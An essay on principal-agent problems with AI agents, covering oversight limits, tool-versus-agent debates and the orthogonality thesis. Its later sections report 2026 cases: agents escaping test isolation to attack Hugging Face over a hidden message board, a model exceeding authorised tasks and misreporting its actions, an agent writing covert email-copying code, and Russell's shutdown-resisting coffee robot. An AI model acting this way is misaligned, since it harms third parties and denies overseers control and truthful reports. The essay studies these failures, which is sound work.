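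An AI agent's aims can differ from its user's, even if the agent is neither greedy nor lazy, when someone has specified only part of what matters. Kolt expects capable agents to reach goals that are easy to measure while sacrificing goals that are not. For example, an agent running an online shop may make a profit through dubious practices, which are much harder to measure than profit.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the usual ways of managing human agents. Principals monitor the agents' work and try to bring their interests closer to the principals' own through deferred pay, profit sharing and reputation.

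A share of the profits can't motivate a system that has no use for money. Developers can partly replace it by rewarding behaviour that scores well in training, but the system then learns whatever raises the score. Written contracts also leave gaps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that contracts between people work anyway because laws and shared norms fill those gaps. For example, a cleaner whose contract mentions only clean desks knows not to throw away the papers on them.

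Language models have picked up many such norms from human writing, which is a good reason to expect them to behave better than the bottle factory. But they have not learned these norms completely. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says an AI system "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

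Dismissal is easier with AI, since a user can stop an agent without notice, but the replacement may be another copy of the same model. The threat of dismissal works on people because they would lose their pay, which an agent doesn't receive. If the threat affected an agent's behaviour at all, the agent might conceal its mistakes. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which would have a reason to stop people switching it off because it couldn't fetch the coffee if they did.

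Reputation is in one respect more useful with AI than with people. An employer who catches one dishonest accountant learns little about the next, but copies of a model share their training, so a fault that one company discovers is a warning to every other company using that model. The warning may no longer apply when the developer releases a new version.

Computers can record everything an agent does, which no employer could do with staff, but somebody still has to read the record. An agent that takes one action a second takes 28,800 in eight hours. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each action would need 80 hours, or two working weeks. Kolt doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act this fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A second AI system could read the record, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

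Courts can make an agent's owner pay for the harm it causes, though they cannot usefully punish the agent itself. Evgeny Zaretskov, the security chief of SOFTSWISS, told ITPro that a company stays accountable because it chose the system and "decided what authority to give it". Liability gives owners a reason to be careful, but it is less effective at preventing harms they could not have foreseen.

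### Whether AI could stay a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people might avoid many of these problems by building AI that only gives advice. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driving to him. A tool in his sense works out which action would best achieve a goal and explains the result to the user, whereas an agent goes on to take the action itself. Karnofsky thought that most software already worked as a tool and that very advanced AI could too. He criticised MIRI (then the Singularity Institute) for neglecting this possibility.

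When the problem is as simple as finding a route, the user can both set the goal and check the plan. A driver who sees that the route crosses a flooded road can pick another. But a plan to reorganise a hospital may have ten thousand steps, and any summary short enough to read has to leave most of them out. If the summary omits a step that the hospital's director would have objected to, her approval is a poor check on the plan.

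The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would choose agents even if tools were safer, partly for economic reasons. Where speed matters, companies that require a person to approve each step will lose business to companies that do not. If each step takes the software one second and approval takes thirty, a hundred steps take less than two minutes without approval and nearly 52 minutes with it.

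Gwern also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, someone trying to find a number between 1 and 1,000 needs at most ten questions if they can ask whether it is above 500, then whether it is above 250 or 750, and so on. If a machine picks the thresholds at random, they will typically need more than a thousand answers. A system that can decide which experiment to run or which page to read next has a similar advantage.

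Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing one kind of task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, requires broad knowledge of the world but no aim beyond finishing the translation. Drexler thought even AI research could be automated this way, without any single system pursuing long-term goals. Gwern's economic argument is also a problem for this proposal, since a customer in a hurry can link the services together and let them run.

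Deployment since then has mostly gone as Gwern expected. AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, normally asked its user to approve each action, but its developers looked forward to a version that would "only require consent for select actions", according to documentation quoted by Kolt. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to order groceries and book flights. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that by November 2026 all major American banks were using agents, in areas including payments and wealth management.

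Developers generally haven't built Drexler's separate services either. They train a general model and sell it for translation, programming and much else. But companies have added some of his limits afterwards. Reuters reports that banks now restrict how long agents can work and what they can access, and that institutions need to record which actions a person approved. One source described this as treating agents "more like employees". The banks are also reviewing ways to disconnect agents that malfunction, and testing backup procedures because disconnection could interrupt loan processing or fraud detection. These measures arguably support Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to control AI much as they control other technology.

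### Whether a more intelligent agent would have better aims

Bostrom argued in 2012 that we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent agent to recognise a foolish aim and drop it. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end.

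Chess programs illustrate the thesis on a small scale. Using much the same search methods as in ordinary chess, programs also play expertly a variant in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. Bostrom added that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same steps useful, such as acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing their goals. If so, an agent could be dangerous without ill will.

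Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that warnings about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine that surpassed people at everything would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and ask whether they are worth having. They consider the orthogonality thesis plausible only for the narrower skill of finding ways to achieve a given goal.

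It could ask, but its answer would depend on what it already cared about. A tobacco executive can understand every argument against selling cigarettes and go on selling them. A system with only the narrower skill could also do a great deal of harm. A better reason for caution about the thesis is that it concerns only what is possible. Developers train an AI system on human writing and reward behaviour that people find acceptable, so they do not choose its goals at random. The thesis therefore gives us a reason not to rely on intelligence to produce good aims, but it does not establish how likely bad ones are.

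In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a similar concern about people, arguing that enhancing human cognition would be dangerous unless people's moral character also improved. It is easier to do great harm than great good. For example, one person can burn down a library in a night, even if it took a century to fill. As scientific knowledge grows and spreads, more people gain the ability to cause a catastrophe.

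The risk that someone will misuse dangerous knowledge rises as more people have it, even if nobody's character changes. Suppose one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could. If 10,000 people know how, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.1%. With ten million, it is about 63%. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into moral enhancement, including drugs that might make people more altruistic or fair.

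Harris replied in 2011 that cognitive enhancement is a large part of moral enhancement, because prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs that better reasoning can correct. He added that people need science to protect them from disease and disaster, so slowing it down would also lead to deaths. He also objected to the drugs, because he thought there would be no virtue in doing right if people could not do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answered that altruistic people are no less free than selfish ones.

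Harris is probably right about some prejudices, but education does not guarantee decency. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates. Harris's point about the harm of slowing science is stronger. Persson and Savulescu's argument may apply even more directly to AI than to the enhancements they had in mind. An agent that provided expert skill to anyone who asked would enable more people to do great harm, and, if Rothenberg is right about the limits of technology, it would not extend their judgment.

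### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI. METR described the agents as coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board.

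This is close to what Wiener feared. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well in the test, but not by breaking into another company.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had also become better at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be useful, but others are limits that people set deliberately.

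Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authorization. They collected 44 real cases and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. In testing, the agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

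The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. Overall, the rate was almost the same at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low (19.3%). Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

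The researchers built the tasks around known failures and deliberately left the forbidden action possible, so the overall rate is not an estimate for everyday use. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Consulting may prevent overstepping, or more cautious agents may both consult more and overstep less. If consulting does help, it gives users some of the control that Karnofsky wanted, but it takes more time, as Gwern pointed out.

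*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines users' own reports of what went wrong in everyday use. Of these reports, 498 (7.5%) describe agents acting outside the intended task, and 276 (4.2%) describe agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. Only 81 are complaints that an agent asked too often. The reports show that agents overstep in ordinary work as well as in tests of hacking. They do not show how often an agent ought to ask, because people are probably less likely to post about an annoying question than about a deleted file.

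### Faults of the tests or a lasting problem

OpenAI called the agents' actions in July unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", in a technical report quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This explanation has considerable merit. The tests required skill at breaking into computers, and OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products, according to Reuters. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) also supports the idea that the set-up matters. In its experiments, agents overstepped only when the options listed for them included a way to do so, and a competitive goal made them more likely to take it.

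Russell was more pessimistic at a conference in November, saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people would get.

Faulty isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. Results from Zhang and colleagues and complaints from ordinary users suggest that the tendency to overstep is not confined to hacking tests. Better isolation would still be worthwhile. *Permitted but Unauthorized* describes experiments in which controls outside the model prevented the harm from overstepping, but agents could still misreport their own state while staying within their limits.

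More capable agents will not necessarily overstep more. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped more than its predecessor, but OpenAI's tests found the fault before release. Across the combinations of model and set-up that Zhang and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3, so the choice of combination makes a considerable difference. Some of the newer models in *Permitted but Unauthorized* declined to overstep, but not reliably, and for reasons other than their lack of authority, so they may overstep when those reasons are absent.

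Researchers need to know what caused a fault to tell whether it will last. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November suggests that this will be difficult. An agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour.
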